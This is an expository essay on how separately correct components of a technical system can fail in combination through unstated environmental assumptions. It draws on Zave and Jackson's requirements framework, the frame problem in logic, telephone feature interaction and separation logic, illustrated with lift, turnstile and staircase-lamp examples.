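# Unstated Environmental Assumptions and Component Interaction Failures

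## Interaction failures, requirements and domain assumptions

The parts of a large technical system are often designed and tested separately by different people. Sometimes every part passes its own tests, but the whole system still does something nobody wanted. Telephone companies encountered this problem early because, from the 1960s on, computer-controlled switches let them add services to the network one at a time. Makers of cars and ordinary software have encountered it since.

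*FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) describes a telephone customer, Bob, who forwards all his calls to Carol, who has switched on Do Not Disturb. When Alice calls Bob, the network forwards the call and Carol's phone rings, because Do Not Disturb does not apply to forwarded calls. Each service works when it is the only one in use. Call forwarding sends Bob's calls to Carol, and Do Not Disturb keeps callers who dial Carol's own number from disturbing her.

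Call Forwarding and Do Not Disturb are components: parts that people design and check separately and then combine with others. Telephone engineers say "feature", which Zave defines as an increment of functionality, usually with a coherent purpose. An interaction failure is a violation of some requirement that appears only when engineers combine components that are each correct alone. (The telephone engineers' own term, feature interaction, is wider and takes in any influence of one feature on another, welcome ones included.)

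The claim under examination is that every interaction failure occurs because the designers of at least one component assumed something about its environment that its specification left out. That environment includes the behaviour of the other components.

Whether this is true depends a good deal on how its terms are defined. During the 1990s, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, computer scientists who worked together at AT&T Bell Laboratories, developed a framework that gives "environment", "specification" and "assumption" exact meanings.

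### Machine and environment

Zave recalls that she and Jackson wanted to write formal specifications but got stuck on basic questions, such as what it means to control an event or refine a requirement. They presented their answers in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997). Carl Gunter, Elsa Gunter, Jackson and Zave condensed those answers in *A reference model for requirements and specifications* (2000).

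The basic distinction is between the machine, which is the computer-based part that the developers will build, and the environment, which is everything outside the machine that bears on its requirements. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) gives the example of a lift controller, whose environment includes the floors, shaft, motor and winding gear, doors, car, buttons, lights and passengers.

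A requirement (R) is a condition on the environment that people want the machine to bring about. One can state it without mentioning the machine. For example, a customer who buys a lift wants the car to come to the floor where somebody pressed the button, and does not care what the software does meanwhile. But the car's position is outside the computer, so how can the computer ensure it?

Some events and states, called shared phenomena, belong to both the machine and its environment. When the controller switches the lift motor on, the programming language and the manufacturer's manual describe the same event in different terms. Similarly, a bit in the computer's memory and a sensor in the shaft share a state. Other phenomena are private to the machine or to the environment. Jackson's examples are a disgruntled passenger who gives up waiting and leaves the lobby, which the machine cannot detect,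 and the position of the heads on the machine's disk drive, which does not affect anyone in the building.

Sharing an event does not mean sharing control of it. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, work this out for a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. A visitor pushes the barrier to an intermediate position, from which it goes on turning by itself and gently pushes the visitor inside. An electrical lock can keep the barrier shut. Five kinds of event matter:

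| Event | What happens | Shared with the machine? | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | A visitor inserts a valid coin | yes | environment |
| Push | A visitor moves the barrier to the intermediate position | yes | environment |
| Enter | The barrier goes fully home and the visitor is inside | no | environment |
| Lock | The turnstile receives a locking signal | yes | machine |
| Unlock | The turnstile receives an unlocking signal | yes | machine |

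Control here means the power to perform an event spontaneously when nothing else rules it out. Visitors control Push, but the machine can prevent a Push by locking the barrier. Visitors also control Coin, and the machine can neither stop a visitor from paying nor make one pay.

### Wishes, facts and specifications

Zave and Jackson borrow two terms from grammar, where an optative verb form expresses a wish and an indicative one states a fact. In their usage, requirements are optative and domain assumptions (E) are indicative. Domain assumptions describe the environment as it would be "without or in spite of the machine", a phrase that the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* takes from the 1997 paper. E is Jackson's label, but K, D and W also appear in the literature.

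The zoo requires that entries never outnumber payments and that the machine not keep out anyone who has paid. Two other properties are facts about the turnstile rather than requirements. Push and Enter alternate, because nobody can enter without pushing and the next visitor cannot push until the previous one is in. Nobody can push the barrier while the lock holds it.

The distinction matters in practice because, as van Lamsweerde points out in *From Worlds to Machines*, engineers can weaken a prescriptive statement or find an alternative to it, but can do neither with a descriptive one. The essay also distinguishes between kinds of assumptions. Some follow from natural law. Others are hypotheses that could turn out false, such as that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°. Expectations prescribe behaviour that the machine cannot enforce, such as that a driver who wants to start will press the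 accelerator. An assumption about a neighbouring component looks most like an expectation, because another team chose that behaviour and may later change it.

A specification (S) describes the machine's behaviour at its interface with the environment. Under Jackson and Zave's rules, it may mention only shared phenomena, constrain only what the machine controls, and depend only on what has already happened. The requirement "entries never outnumber payments" breaks these rules because the machine has no access to Enter events. Developers must rely on E to turn this requirement into something a programmer can use.

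Because Push and Enter alternate, entries can never outnumber pushes. It is therefore enough to keep pushes from outnumbering coins, and the machine can count both. It cannot produce coins, so it has to prevent pushes, which it can do only through the lock. The specification therefore requires the machine to send a Lock signal when the number of pushes reaches the number of coins, and to send no Unlock signal until another coin arrives. This must be stricter than the original requirement because nothing can stop an Enter once the Push has happened.

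Hydraulic damping in the turnstile guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a Push and the Enter that follows, and at least 10 more before the next Push. The machine therefore has 760 milliseconds after a Push to lock the turnstile. It can use that time to wait for another coin, which would make locking unnecessary. This time limit depends entirely on E. If a repairman later replaced the damper with a faster one, the machine could meet its specification in full and still let in a visitor who had not paid. Jackson and Zave remark that developers who want to exploit such properties must write them down.

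### What it takes for the requirement to follow

The relation between the three descriptions fits on one line:

E, S ⊢ R

If a machine that satisfies S operates in an environment with the properties in E, the environment will have the properties in R. The sign ⊢ stands for entailment. (Logicians happen to call it the turnstile.)

*A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of lecture slides by Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), gives a simple example. The specification, S, is that a traffic light never shows green in two crossing directions at once. The requirement is that crossing traffic does not collide. S ensures this only if we also assume that drivers obey the lights, cars work and the power stays on. Whether the assumption about power can go unstated depends on the place. The slides suggest that where power cuts are common, the specification should provide for a battery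 that flashes the lights red in all directions.

Jackson insists that the relation is an entailment and not an implication, so R must be deducible "with no further knowledge of the environment". Unless it is a tautology, the implication E ∧ S ⇒ R would be a further assertion about the environment, beyond those in E. The distinction matters when an engineer forgets to write down an assumption, such as how far a lift car coasts after the motor cuts out. The implication may well be true in a particular building, because the car happens to coast the right distance and stops at the floor whenever the listed assumptions hold and the controller does its job. Anybody who rides the lift regularly will see the implication confirmed every day. But the entailment fails, because nobody can work out from the premises as written where the car will stop.

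In this framework, an unstated assumption is a premise missing from a proof. As long as the environment does not change, the implication can remain true and the gap can go unnoticed, but an attempt to prove the entailment exposes it immediately.

A proof that the specification S meets the requirements R under the environmental assumptions E is not enough by itself, since in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes Zave and Jackson's five conditions from 1997 for the work on requirements to be complete: the customer has accepted R as a full expression of what they want; somebody has checked that E is true of the environment; S keeps to the rules for specifications; there is a proof that R follows from E and S (E, S ⊢ R); and there is a proof that E and S are consistent (E,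 S ⊬ ⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction). Jureta shows that without the last condition, every specification that contradicts itself would count as a solution. The original wording describes the check on E as informal. The proofs show that R follows from E and S and that E and S are consistent, but only somebody's knowledge of the world can establish that E is true.

The 2000 reference model states the conditions with quantifiers. Let *e* stand for what the environment does and *s* for what the machine does. Adequacy is then

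∀*e*, *s*: E ∧ S ⇒ R

In words, every conceivable course of events that fits both E and S also fits R. The formula uses an arrow instead of the turnstile, but it still meets Jackson's aim because it covers every conceivable course of events. The implication must therefore also hold in buildings where the car coasts a different distance.

The simplest form of consistency is that at least one course of events fits both descriptions:

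∃*e*, *s*: E ∧ S

Gunter and the other three authors want more than this, with reason. "No visitor inserts a coin while the barrier is turning" contradicts nothing in the description of the zoo's turnstile, and it might make some proof shorter. No software can make it true. A specification that contained it would pass the weak test by forbidding things which the machine has no power to forbid. The stronger requirement is relative consistency: whatever the environment does within the limits of E, the machine must have a response open to it that S permits. For events which the machine cannot prevent, one can write this, in simplified form, as

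∀*e*: (∃*s*: E) ⇒ (∃*s*: E ∧ S)

Not everyone accepts the formula as a full account of requirements. *Mixed-Variable Requirements Roadmaps* (2011) objects that it offers no way to choose between two specifications that both satisfy it, and recommends a different consequence relation that tolerates contradictions and lets new premises cancel old conclusions. The objection about choice is fair but matters little for interaction failures, where the question is whether a requirement holds at all. Godfrey and colleagues raise a concern that is harder to set aside: E and R can only approximate the real world they describe, and even S becomes informal for systems that learn from data. They therefore treat the formula as a guideline for asking the right questions.

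The framework is still used in this way. *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage* (2026), a study of how much of a software product AI agents can operate, treats a button click and a call from an agent's tool interface as two different shared phenomena that give access to the same capability. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies the framework to machine learning and warns that a requirement may fail "even when the specification appears correct" if the domain assumptions are incomplete or unrealistic, or if events violate them.

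### A lift that stops in the wrong place

Jackson's lift has numbers, which makes it possible to watch a domain assumption at work. The controller has to bring the car up to a floor and stop it there. It can set the direction of the motor, switch the motor on and off, and read a sensor at each floor. About the environment Jackson lists these properties, among others:

- If the motor goes on with its direction set to up, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
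- The car can move only vertically, from one floor to the next.
- The sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inch above it.
- If the motor goes off while it is raising the car, the car halts after rising a further 8 inches.

The obvious specification is to set the direction to up, switch the motor on, wait until the sensor at the wanted floor comes on, and then switch the motor off. The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car then coasts 8 inches, so it stops a quarter of an inch low. Jackson does not say how large a step the customer would accept. If it is half an inch in either direction, R holds, and it would hold for any coasting distance between 7.75 and 8.75 inches.

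The second component in this example is invented and does not appear in Jackson's paper. Some years later, the building's owner buys a brake unit from another firm. Its makers had one requirement, that a car should travel no more than 6 inches after losing motor power. They tested the unit alone, and it stops a car in 5 inches. With the brake installed, the controller behaves exactly as it did before. The sensor comes on at −8.25 inches, the motor turns off, and the car stops at −8.25 + 5 = −3.25, leaving passengers with a step of 3.25 inches.

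The controller meets its specification and the brake meets its own requirement, so neither firm would find a fault by testing its product again. The controller's log would not help much either. The floor sensor stays on from 8.25 inches below the floor to a quarter of an inch above it, so it gives the same reading for a car stranded 3.25 inches below the floor as for one that stops correctly. If the new brake had lengthened the coasting distance to 9 inches instead of shortening it, the car would have stopped three quarters of an inch too high and the sensor would have gone off again, which a more elaborate specification could have used to detect the failure.

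The proof of E, S ⊢ R is still valid, but the car stops in the wrong place because one of the statements in E is no longer true. Godfrey and colleagues list three possible remedies when R does not follow from E and S: strengthen the specification, strengthen the domain knowledge, or weaken the requirement. Strengthening S so that the car stops level with the floor from a 5-inch coast would mean keeping the motor running for another 3.25 inches after the sensor comes on. The controller has no sensor at that point, so it would need a timer, which would add an assumption about how fast the car moves. Weakening R would mean warning passengers about the step between the car and the floor. Strengthening E takes only one line on paper, stating that nothing except the motor and winding gear slows the car, but that line is false until somebody removes the brake bolted to the lift.

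The lift example also shows a problem with claiming that a specification "left something out". Jackson recorded the assumed figure of 8 inches but not the circumstances under which it holds, so a brake can falsify an assumption that had looked complete.

A second kind of omission is deliberate. As Jackson describes it, a specification lets programmers reason about the software without mentioning the customer's requirement or the properties of the environment. This makes it a useful document to pass between people who know about lifts and people who know about code. But a developer who takes the controller to another building with only its specification has no record of the 8 inches, because that assumption was in E rather than S, and only the engineers who did the proof had E. Taken literally, then, the claim that a specification leaves out what it assumes is true of nearly every specification,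 including those that never cause trouble. The claim is interesting only if it is about assumptions that were also missing from E, or that nobody passed on along with S.

### Other components as environment

In Jackson's account, a brake can be part of a lift controller's environment, even though both are machines, because "machine" and "environment" are relative terms. They distinguish what a given team has to build from what it finds already there. For the developers of an operating system kernel, the machine is the kernel and the hardware it uses, and the environment is the rest of the computer and all the programs that will run on it. For the developers of one of those programs, the program is part of the machine and the kernel is part of the environment.

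So when two teams build two components, each component is part of the other's environment. The lift controller's E has to be true of a world in which the brake is working, and the brake's E of a world in which the controller is. The framework allows for this but does not draw attention to it. Jackson and Zave recognise only two agents, the machine and the environment, and say they emphasise a fixed environment that the machine must accommodate. They contrast this with the approach of Martin Feather and others, who design the parts of the environment along with the machine, and they call both approaches legitimate. A fixed environment is a reasonable model for a turnstile at a zoo gate, but less so for a telephone network that gains a new feature every few months.

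Even the classification of events can contain hidden assumptions about other components. Jackson and Zave say that the machine controls Lock and Unlock events, meaning that none happens unless the machine causes it. Suppose, in another invented example, that the zoo connects its fire alarm to the same turnstile so that the alarm can also unlock it. The alarm unlocks the barrier, then a visitor inserts a coin, and the machine, which has no record of the alarm's signal, sends a second Unlock in a row. Jackson and Zave assert only that the lock works as long as Unlock and Lock alternate. Under any other sequence, the mechanism might ignore the extra signal, break, or stay locked or unlocked for good. Their specification avoids such sequences by having the machine alternate its own signals, which is sufficient only if no other component sends any.

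Jackson also specifies that E describes the environment as it will be once the machine is in place and working. "True regardless of the machine" therefore does not mean "true before the machine arrives". New systems change their surroundings, and the engineer needs the properties that hold after the change. Changes in traffic patterns and human habits are notoriously hard to foresee, and if the forecast is wrong, E will be false.

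Jackson is mainly concerned with changes caused by the new machine itself, but the reasoning applies to changes from any source. If E has to be true while the system is running, it has to account for everything else that will be running then, including components that another firm has not yet designed. Van Lamsweerde distinguishes the world as it is from the world as it will be, and adds later versions of that world and, for product lines, variants for different customers. Engineers need to re-examine what the machine shares with its surroundings for each of these, but the designers of a component used in twenty products may have seen only one of its twenty environments.

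In Carol's case, R is that her phone does not ring while Do Not Disturb is on. Zave gives no specification for the feature, but a plausible one is not to ring Carol's phone when somebody dials her number and the feature is on. R follows from this only if every call that would ring Carol's phone is a call to her number. That premise is true in a network with no other features, and so obvious that hardly anybody would think to write it down, but Call Forwarding makes it false. The designers of Do Not Disturb could have checked their E against the network of the day, found it correct, and still been wrong about the network in which customers would use the feature.

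Van Lamsweerde gives a similar example from a car, in which a controller releases the handbrake when the engine speeds up so that the driver doesn't have to. The specification says that when the engine speed variable is "up", the controller sets the handbrake variable to "off". If both variables match the physical engine and brake, it follows that the brake comes off whenever the engine speeds up. That is a requirement of sorts, but drivers want the brake to come off when they mean to start and at no other time. Proving this takes two more premises, that the engine speeds up if and only if the driver presses the accelerator, and that the driver presses the accelerator if and only if they mean to start.

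The car also has air conditioning, which speeds up the engine when it starts, so the brake can come off when the driver doesn't want it to. Van Lamsweerde judges this obstacle critical, and very likely on hot summer days. The narrow requirement, that the brake comes off when the engine speeds up, still holds. A team that had written only this requirement as its R would have a sound proof and a controller that passes every test, but the car may still roll away. The failure violates only the requirement about what the driver wants. Van Lamsweerde suggests either a rule that ignores increases in engine speed caused by the air conditioning or a separate button for the brake.

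This leaves open how far an engineer should look. Jackson, as van Lamsweerde reports, suggests keeping to the subject matter of the problem, so that somebody working on handbrakes need not consider damping devices. Van Lamsweerde agrees in general but thinks interaction problems may call for a wider scope, since air conditioning also seems to have nothing to do with handbrakes. The formula makes explicit the premise that the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the pedal. An engineer who sees this in writing can ask whether it is true, but the formula doesn't indicate that the air conditioner is what to check.

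## The frame problem and the assumption that nothing else changes

Several of the premises that failed in the examples so far have the same form. The designers assumed that Carol's phone rings only when somebody dials her number, that the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the pedal, and that the turnstile unlocks only when the zoo's own machine sends the signal. In each case they knew one cause of a change and took it to be the only one. People seldom write down the assumption that there are no other causes. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two early researchers in artificial intelligence, found that they could prove little about actions without it.

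McCarthy and Hayes wanted a computer to prove from written facts that a plan would succeed. One plan was to look up someone's number in the phone book and then dial it. Their premises included that the caller has a phone book and a telephone, that the other person is at home and listed, that the caller learns a number by looking it up, and that dialling it starts a conversation. These premises did not prove that the plan would work, because they did not rule out the telephone vanishing or the other person going out while the caller was reading. McCarthy and Hayes had to add that looking up a number does not affect whether the caller has a telephone or the other person is at home, and they named the general difficulty the frame problem.

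Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, gives a smaller example. Alice is in a room and Bob is not, and then Bob enters. With subscripts 0 and 1 for before and after, the premises are

In₀(Alice), ¬In₀(Bob), Enter(Bob), ∀x (Enter(x) → In₁(x))

The last premise is a law of change: anybody who enters is in the room afterwards. The premises imply that Bob is in the room, but not that Alice still is, because a law about what an action changes implies nothing about what the action leaves unchanged. All four premises would also be true if Alice had climbed out of the window as Bob came in.

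One can add the missing statements, which logicians call frame axioms, by hand. With n actions and m properties, there are n × m pairs to consider, and in nearly all of them the action does not affect the property. *Introduction to Situation Calculus* (Soutchanski, 2025) puts the worst case at 2 × n × m axioms, because each pair can need one axiom for when the property is true and another for when it is false. A model of a modest building with 20 actions and 30 properties would then need up to 1,200 frame axioms, and each new action would add up to 60 more. Most would be absurd to write out. Soutchanski's examples include axioms stating that an object keeps its colour when somebody opens a door or when a country elects a new prime minister.

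The person writing the axioms also has to think of every one. That is hard enough for a single author. When two firms build two components, somebody has to state that the first firm's actions leave the second firm's properties alone, and neither firm knows enough about the other's product to do it. (McCarthy and Hayes raised a separate difficulty too, that laws of change have unlimited exceptions: the page with the number on it may be torn out.)

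### Procedures that do more than their specification asks

Programmers have the same problem when they specify a procedure by a precondition, which must hold before it runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. Suppose a university specifies a procedure that enrols a student on a course. The precondition is that the course has a free place, and the postcondition is that the student is on the course list. A procedure that adds the student but also erases everybody's grades still meets this specification.

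Alexander Borgida, John Mylopoulos and Raymond Reiter addressed this problem in a 1993 paper whose title begins "...And Nothing Else Changes", and again in 1995. They identified the problem that pre- and postconditions cannot express that a procedure changes only what it has to. An author can list in every postcondition what stays the same, such as grades and fees, but the result is long and hard to revise. The problem is worst in object-oriented programs, where a programmer may later extend a class with properties its first author did not know about. Adding "and nothing else changes" is not precise enough either, because enrolling a student also reduces the number of free places, a change that everybody wants but the postcondition did not mention.

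Their remedy, adapted from artificial intelligence, was to go through the properties instead of the procedures and ask what can change each one. For grades, the answer might be that if a student's grade is different after a procedure has run, that procedure was the one for recording grades, and it ran for that student. This is called an explanation closure axiom, and it replaces the frame axioms about grades for every other procedure. Writing it can also remind the author of other ways a grade can change, such as that withdrawing from a course is supposed to delete it.

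The idea goes back at least to 1987, when, according to *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*, Andrew Haas proposed it for a "serial world", in which one action follows another. In the paper's example, if a robot was holding an object and after the next action no longer is, that action was the robot putting the object down. This is reasonable for a robot alone in a laboratory, but it stops being true when a second robot arrives that can take things out of the first one's hand.

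In *Framing the frame problem (new paper)*, Meyer lists framing, the task of specifying what a program leaves unchanged, among the most vexing open problems in verifying object-oriented programs. His method infers the frame from each routine's postcondition and separately computes which properties the routine changes, so programmers don't have to write frames. A reader commenting under the announcement objects that the class has no names for many of the things that must stay the same, such as objects in independent classes or features that a subclass introduces later. The reader considers this the real problem, rather than having to repeat "x is as before".

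The objection is stronger for components from different firms, and explanation closure answers only part of it. A closure axiom for grades covers every procedure, including those its author has never heard of, but it applies only to grades. Someone must still know that a property exists before they can write an axiom for it.

### One lamp and two components

Reiter turned explanation closure into a general recipe in 1991. In the notation that Soutchanski uses, *s* is a situation, *a* is an action, and do(*a*, *s*) is the situation that results from doing *a* in *s*. A property that can differ between situations is a fluent. Every fluent F gets one successor state axiom, here without F's other arguments:

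F(do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ γ⁺(*a*, *s*) ∨ (F(*s*) ∧ ¬γ⁻(*a*, *s*))

The formula γ⁺ lists all the ways an action can make F true, and γ⁻ lists all the ways an action can make F false. F therefore holds after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false.

Take a lamp on a staircase, with a controller that can perform two actions, switchOn and switchOff. (The example is invented.) The laws of change are

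*a* = switchOn → On(do(*a*, *s*))

*a* = switchOff → ¬On(do(*a*, *s*))

These leave open whether the lamp goes out when somebody opens the front door. Reiter's next step is to assume causal completeness, meaning that the listed effects are all the effects there are. That gives two closure axioms:

¬On(*s*) ∧ On(do(*a*, *s*)) → *a* = switchOn

On(*s*) ∧ ¬On(do(*a*, *s*)) → *a* = switchOff

If the lamp came on, somebody switched it on, and if it went out, somebody switched it off. The four lines together amount to the successor state axiom for the lamp:

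On(do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ *a* = switchOn ∨ (On(*s*) ∧ *a* ≠ switchOff)

A building with 20 actions and 30 properties needs 30 successor state axioms and 20 axioms for the preconditions of the actions, a total of 50 where there might have been 1,200. (Soutchanski's count leaves out the statements that differently named actions are different. There are roughly as many of these as the square of the number of actions.) Proofs do not become correspondingly shorter, because successor state axioms solve only the representational part of the frame problem, as Thielscher (1999) points out in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*. Finding the state of all 30 properties after ten actions still requires working out each property at every step.

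The axiom is short because it applies to every action *a*, including opening the front door, electing a prime minister, and actions that no one has invented yet.

Suppose the requirement is that the lamp, once on, stays on until somebody switches it off at the wall, so that nobody is left on the stairs in the dark. With the successor state axiom in E, the proof takes one line. If the lamp is on and the next action is anything but switchOff, the axiom's right-hand side is true, so the lamp is still on afterwards.

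Then the owner buys an energy-saving timer from another firm. At eleven every night it performs an action of its own, timerOff, with the effect

¬On(do(timerOff, *s*))

Somebody switches the lamp on at 10:59 and starts up the stairs. A minute later the timer turns it off. Since timerOff is not switchOff, the controller's axiom implies that the lamp is still on. The controller works as before, and it is still true that switchOn turns the lamp on and switchOff turns it off. But the assumption that only these two actions change the lamp is no longer true. If the timer's makers promised that the lamp would stay dark until morning, they likewise assumed that nothing else could turn it on.

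The correct axiom for this staircase is

On(do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ *a* = switchOn ∨ (On(*s*) ∧ *a* ≠ switchOff ∧ *a* ≠ timerOff)

Neither firm could have written the axiom for the lamp, because its author has to know about everything that can act on the lamp. Soutchanski lists modularity as one of the things a solution to the frame problem should offer, meaning that whoever extends the model should only have to add new laws of change. Reiter's recipe achieves this if both firms hand over their laws of change and somebody then builds the axiom from the combined list. But if each firm hands over a finished axiom, the two may contradict each other.

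### Losing a conclusion by adding a premise

Classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. This also applies to a successor state axiom, which is an ordinary sentence of classical logic. So when an engineer adds the timer's law to the controller's axiom, the premises imply both that the lamp is still on and that it is not. Zave and Jackson's separate consistency proof is meant to detect this inconsistency.

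Closure, the step that produces the axiom, is non-monotonic because adding a premise can remove a conclusion. If the list contains only switchOn and switchOff, closure implies that the lamp stays on when the timer acts. That conclusion no longer follows once timerOff is added to the list. People reason the same way with a railway timetable. If it shows no train at 3:15, they conclude that none runs then, and they drop that conclusion if the railway prints a supplement listing one.

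This step is easy to overlook once the axiom is written down, because the axiom looks like any other fact about lamps. *Explanation Closure, Action Closure* describes Reiter's method as one for cases where the known laws cover every way the change can come about. Deciding whether a particular staircase is such a case requires facts about that staircase, and is part of what the last section called the informal check that E is true.

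Reiter had earlier proposed making the non-monotonic step part of the logic itself. Applied to the lamp, his 1980 frame default, as Lifschitz explains it, would be the rule that if the lamp is on, and nothing known contradicts its still being on after the action, we conclude that it is still on. When somebody adds the timer's law, the rule no longer applies to timerOff, so the two firms can pool their laws of change without contradiction.

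The default is convenient, but it makes the problem harder to detect. The timer would contradict a written closure axiom, and a program can find that contradiction. Under the default, the conclusion that had protected people on the stairs no longer follows, and the engineers will notice only if they try to prove the requirement again. A worse case, and probably the usual one, is that the controller's designers wrote down only the two laws of change. The timer's law contradicts neither of them, so the missing premise goes unnoticed, as the lift's coasting distance might, until somebody attempts the proof.

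McCarthy proposed a method, related to Reiter's default, that prefers the histories with the fewest abnormal changes. Researchers at Yale then showed that it could fail on a simple story in which somebody loads a gun, waits, and shoots at a man named Fred. Fred should die, but the theory equally allows a history in which the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait and he survives. According to Lifschitz, this made people doubt Reiter's default as well, although the counterexample had not used it. The doubts faded after researchers discovered in 1987 that programs in the language Prolog are closely related to default rules. Three facts and three Prolog rules are now enough to derive that Alice and Bob are both in the room.

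### Telephone features as changes to the old service

Hugo Velthuijsen made this point about telephony in 1995, in *Issues of Non-Monotonicity in Feature-Interaction Detection*. *Feature interaction*, a 2002 review by Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, credits him as the first to articulate it and reports that he suggested non-monotonic logics as the solution. The central difficulty, according to the review, is that adding a feature nearly always means modifying the original service.

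Calder (1998), in *What Use are Formal Design and Analysis Methods to Telecommunications Services?*, treats this as part of a more general problem, that new features are usually non-conservative extensions of existing services. A conservative extension adds statements about new matters without changing what one can prove about the old ones. Call Waiting is non-conservative because some callers who ring an engaged phone no longer get the busy tone that all such callers got before. Calder lists the lack of good mechanisms for non-conservative extensions among the weaknesses of formal methods in telephony.

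In *Feature Interaction as a Satisfiability Problem*, Areces, Bouma and de Rijke (1999) describe the old service, a basic telephone system, completely. Their model has rules for lifting the receiver, dialling and hanging up. It also has frame axioms, under which any action not listed for a given state leaves that state unchanged. They could write these out because the model has only a few subscribers and actions.

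Areces and colleagues then add call screening, which lets a subscriber block calls from particular people. Simply adding a statement that a blocked caller's call never makes the subscriber's phone ring makes the model inconsistent, even with no second feature present, because the model still contains the rule that anybody with a dial tone who dials an idle phone makes it ring. They conclude that adding a feature "always modifies, and hence contradicts" a completely modelled basic system. They therefore define a feature as an edit to the model. Screening replaces the old dialling rule with one that applies only to callers who are not blocked, and adds another that gives blocked callers the busy tone.

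If features are defined as edits, a contradiction that remains after both edits can count as an interaction between the features. Areces and colleagues work through a case much like Carol's. B forwards calls to C, C has blocked A, and A calls B. In a real network, A gets through to C. In the model, the forwarding rule connects the call to C, the screening rule forbids it, and a mechanical procedure finds the contradiction. One step in the derivation uses a frame axiom stating that B's phone stays idle while A lifts the receiver. Without that axiom, the model would not determine whether B is idle when A dials, and the derivation would stop. Engineers therefore need frame assumptions even to find out which other assumptions fail.

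The modelling also revealed an assumption in the forwarding rule. In the first version, dialling a number triggered forwarding. But a forwarded call reaches the next phone without anybody dialling that phone's number, so if its owner had also switched on forwarding, the call was not forwarded again. Areces and colleagues found that they had limited every call to one forwarding, and had to add new internal states to the network to lift the limit. Completeness also made checking slow. In preliminary experiments, the time needed to check just the basic service for consistency grew exponentially with the number of subscribers.

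Calder and colleagues report that most researchers did not follow Velthuijsen's suggestion, but stayed with monotonic frameworks and devised special techniques to cope. They single out Hall's proposal, which divides each feature's behaviour into a foreground and a background. A new feature may then disturb the basic service, and many apparent interactions prove spurious because they are only one feature's foreground overriding another's background. The division is useful, but somebody has to decide which behaviour is background. If the lamp's staying on is classed as background, the timer may override it, even though staying on is the lamp's purpose for a person halfway up the stairs.

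### Naming what a component touches

Around 2000 John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed separation logic, which deals with framing inside a computer's memory. It builds on statements of the form {P} C {Q}: if P holds before the command C runs, C will not go wrong, and if it finishes, Q will hold. The new element is a connective, ∗. The formula P ∗ X is true when one can divide the memory into two parts that do not overlap, with P true of one and X true of the other. The frame rule is then

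from {P} C {Q}, infer {P ∗ X} C {Q ∗ X}

with the side condition that C changes no variable that occurs in X. (Textbooks write R for X, but R already stands for the requirement here.)

Write *p* ↦ 1 for a piece of memory consisting of one cell, at address *p*, that holds 1. A command that stores 2 at address *p* satisfies {*p* ↦ 1} C {*p* ↦ 2}. By the frame rule, it also satisfies

{*p* ↦ 1 ∗ *q* ↦ 7} C {*p* ↦ 2 ∗ *q* ↦ 7}

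The cell at *q* still holds 7, without anyone having to write an axiom about *q*. This inference would be unsafe if *p* and *q* could refer to the same cell, but ∗ rules that out.

The side condition is needed because variables such as *p* are not part of the memory that ∗ divides. The command that adds 1 to *p* touches no cell, so one can prove it with an empty memory before and after. Without the side condition, one could then add *p* ↦ 7 on both sides and conclude that *p* still points to a cell holding 7, when it now points to the next address.

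The rule is sound because {P} C {Q} requires P to account for every existing cell that C reads, writes or frees. A command that accesses any other existing cell counts as having gone wrong. An ordinary postcondition that does not mention the grades permits a procedure to erase them. In separation logic, a procedure that erases the grades has no provable specification unless its precondition includes them.

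Suppose the state of the staircase lamp is a cell in memory at address *lamp*. The timer's specification has to mention this cell, since the timer writes to it. To carry the fact that the lamp is on past the timer's action, an engineer would need the precondition *lamp* ↦ on ∗ *lamp* ↦ on, with one copy for the timer to change and one to keep. No memory satisfies this, because a single cell cannot lie in two separate parts. So the proof that the lamp stays on breaks down at the point where the timer runs. The controller's designers did not need to know about timers, and nobody had to list everything that can affect the lamp. Each component only had to declare the cells that it uses itself. (If the two run at the same time, the engineer also needs a statement of what each may do to the lamp while the other is working, which is the subject of rely/guarantee reasoning.)

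The guarantee covers only memory, and only while nothing but the verified programs writes to it. Suppose the building also has window blinds that open and close according to a brightness sensor on the stairs. The lamp's program writes to *lamp*, and the blinds' program reads a different cell, *lux*. By the frame rule, switching on the lamp leaves *lux* unchanged, which is correct as far as the program goes. But a moment later, light from the lamp reaches the sensor, the sensor hardware writes a new value to *lux*, and the blinds move. A fan can set off a movement sensor in the same indirect way.

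In a computer, the memory cells are numbered and a cell changes only when something writes to it, so an author can finish the list of cells a component touches and a program can check it. Nobody has such a numbering for the physical quantities in a stairwell. An author could write that a lamp affects the brightness, gives off heat and draws current, and still not know whether the list was complete. Soutchanski gives the same warning about Reiter's axioms, which work only if the modeller has already worked out all the indirect effects of each action and written them in as direct ones. He calls this a strong assumption. The lift controller and the new brake share no variables, so a separation-logic proof of the controller's program would remain valid while the car stopped 3.25 inches below the floor.

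## The argument that every interaction failure is a failed assumption

A diagram of the lift's control system would probably show no line between the controller and the new brake. Parnas (1971), in *Information distribution aspects of design methodology*, warned that such diagrams mislead. He was studying how to divide a large program into modules, parts that different people can write separately, and he defined the connections between modules as "the assumptions which the modules make about each other". Many engineers took the connections to be the points where one module passes control or data to another, which Parnas called a "highly dangerous oversimplification". By his definition, an assumption about the 8 inches of coasting connects the controller to the brake, even though no wire does.

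A team can therefore safely change a module only in ways that respect what the programmers of other modules have assumed about it. Parnas thought this was difficult because good programmers use whatever they know. If they learn that another module keeps its list sorted, they may write code that depends on the order, perhaps without recording that it does. His remedy was to hide a module's internals from other teams and give them a precise description of its interface instead.

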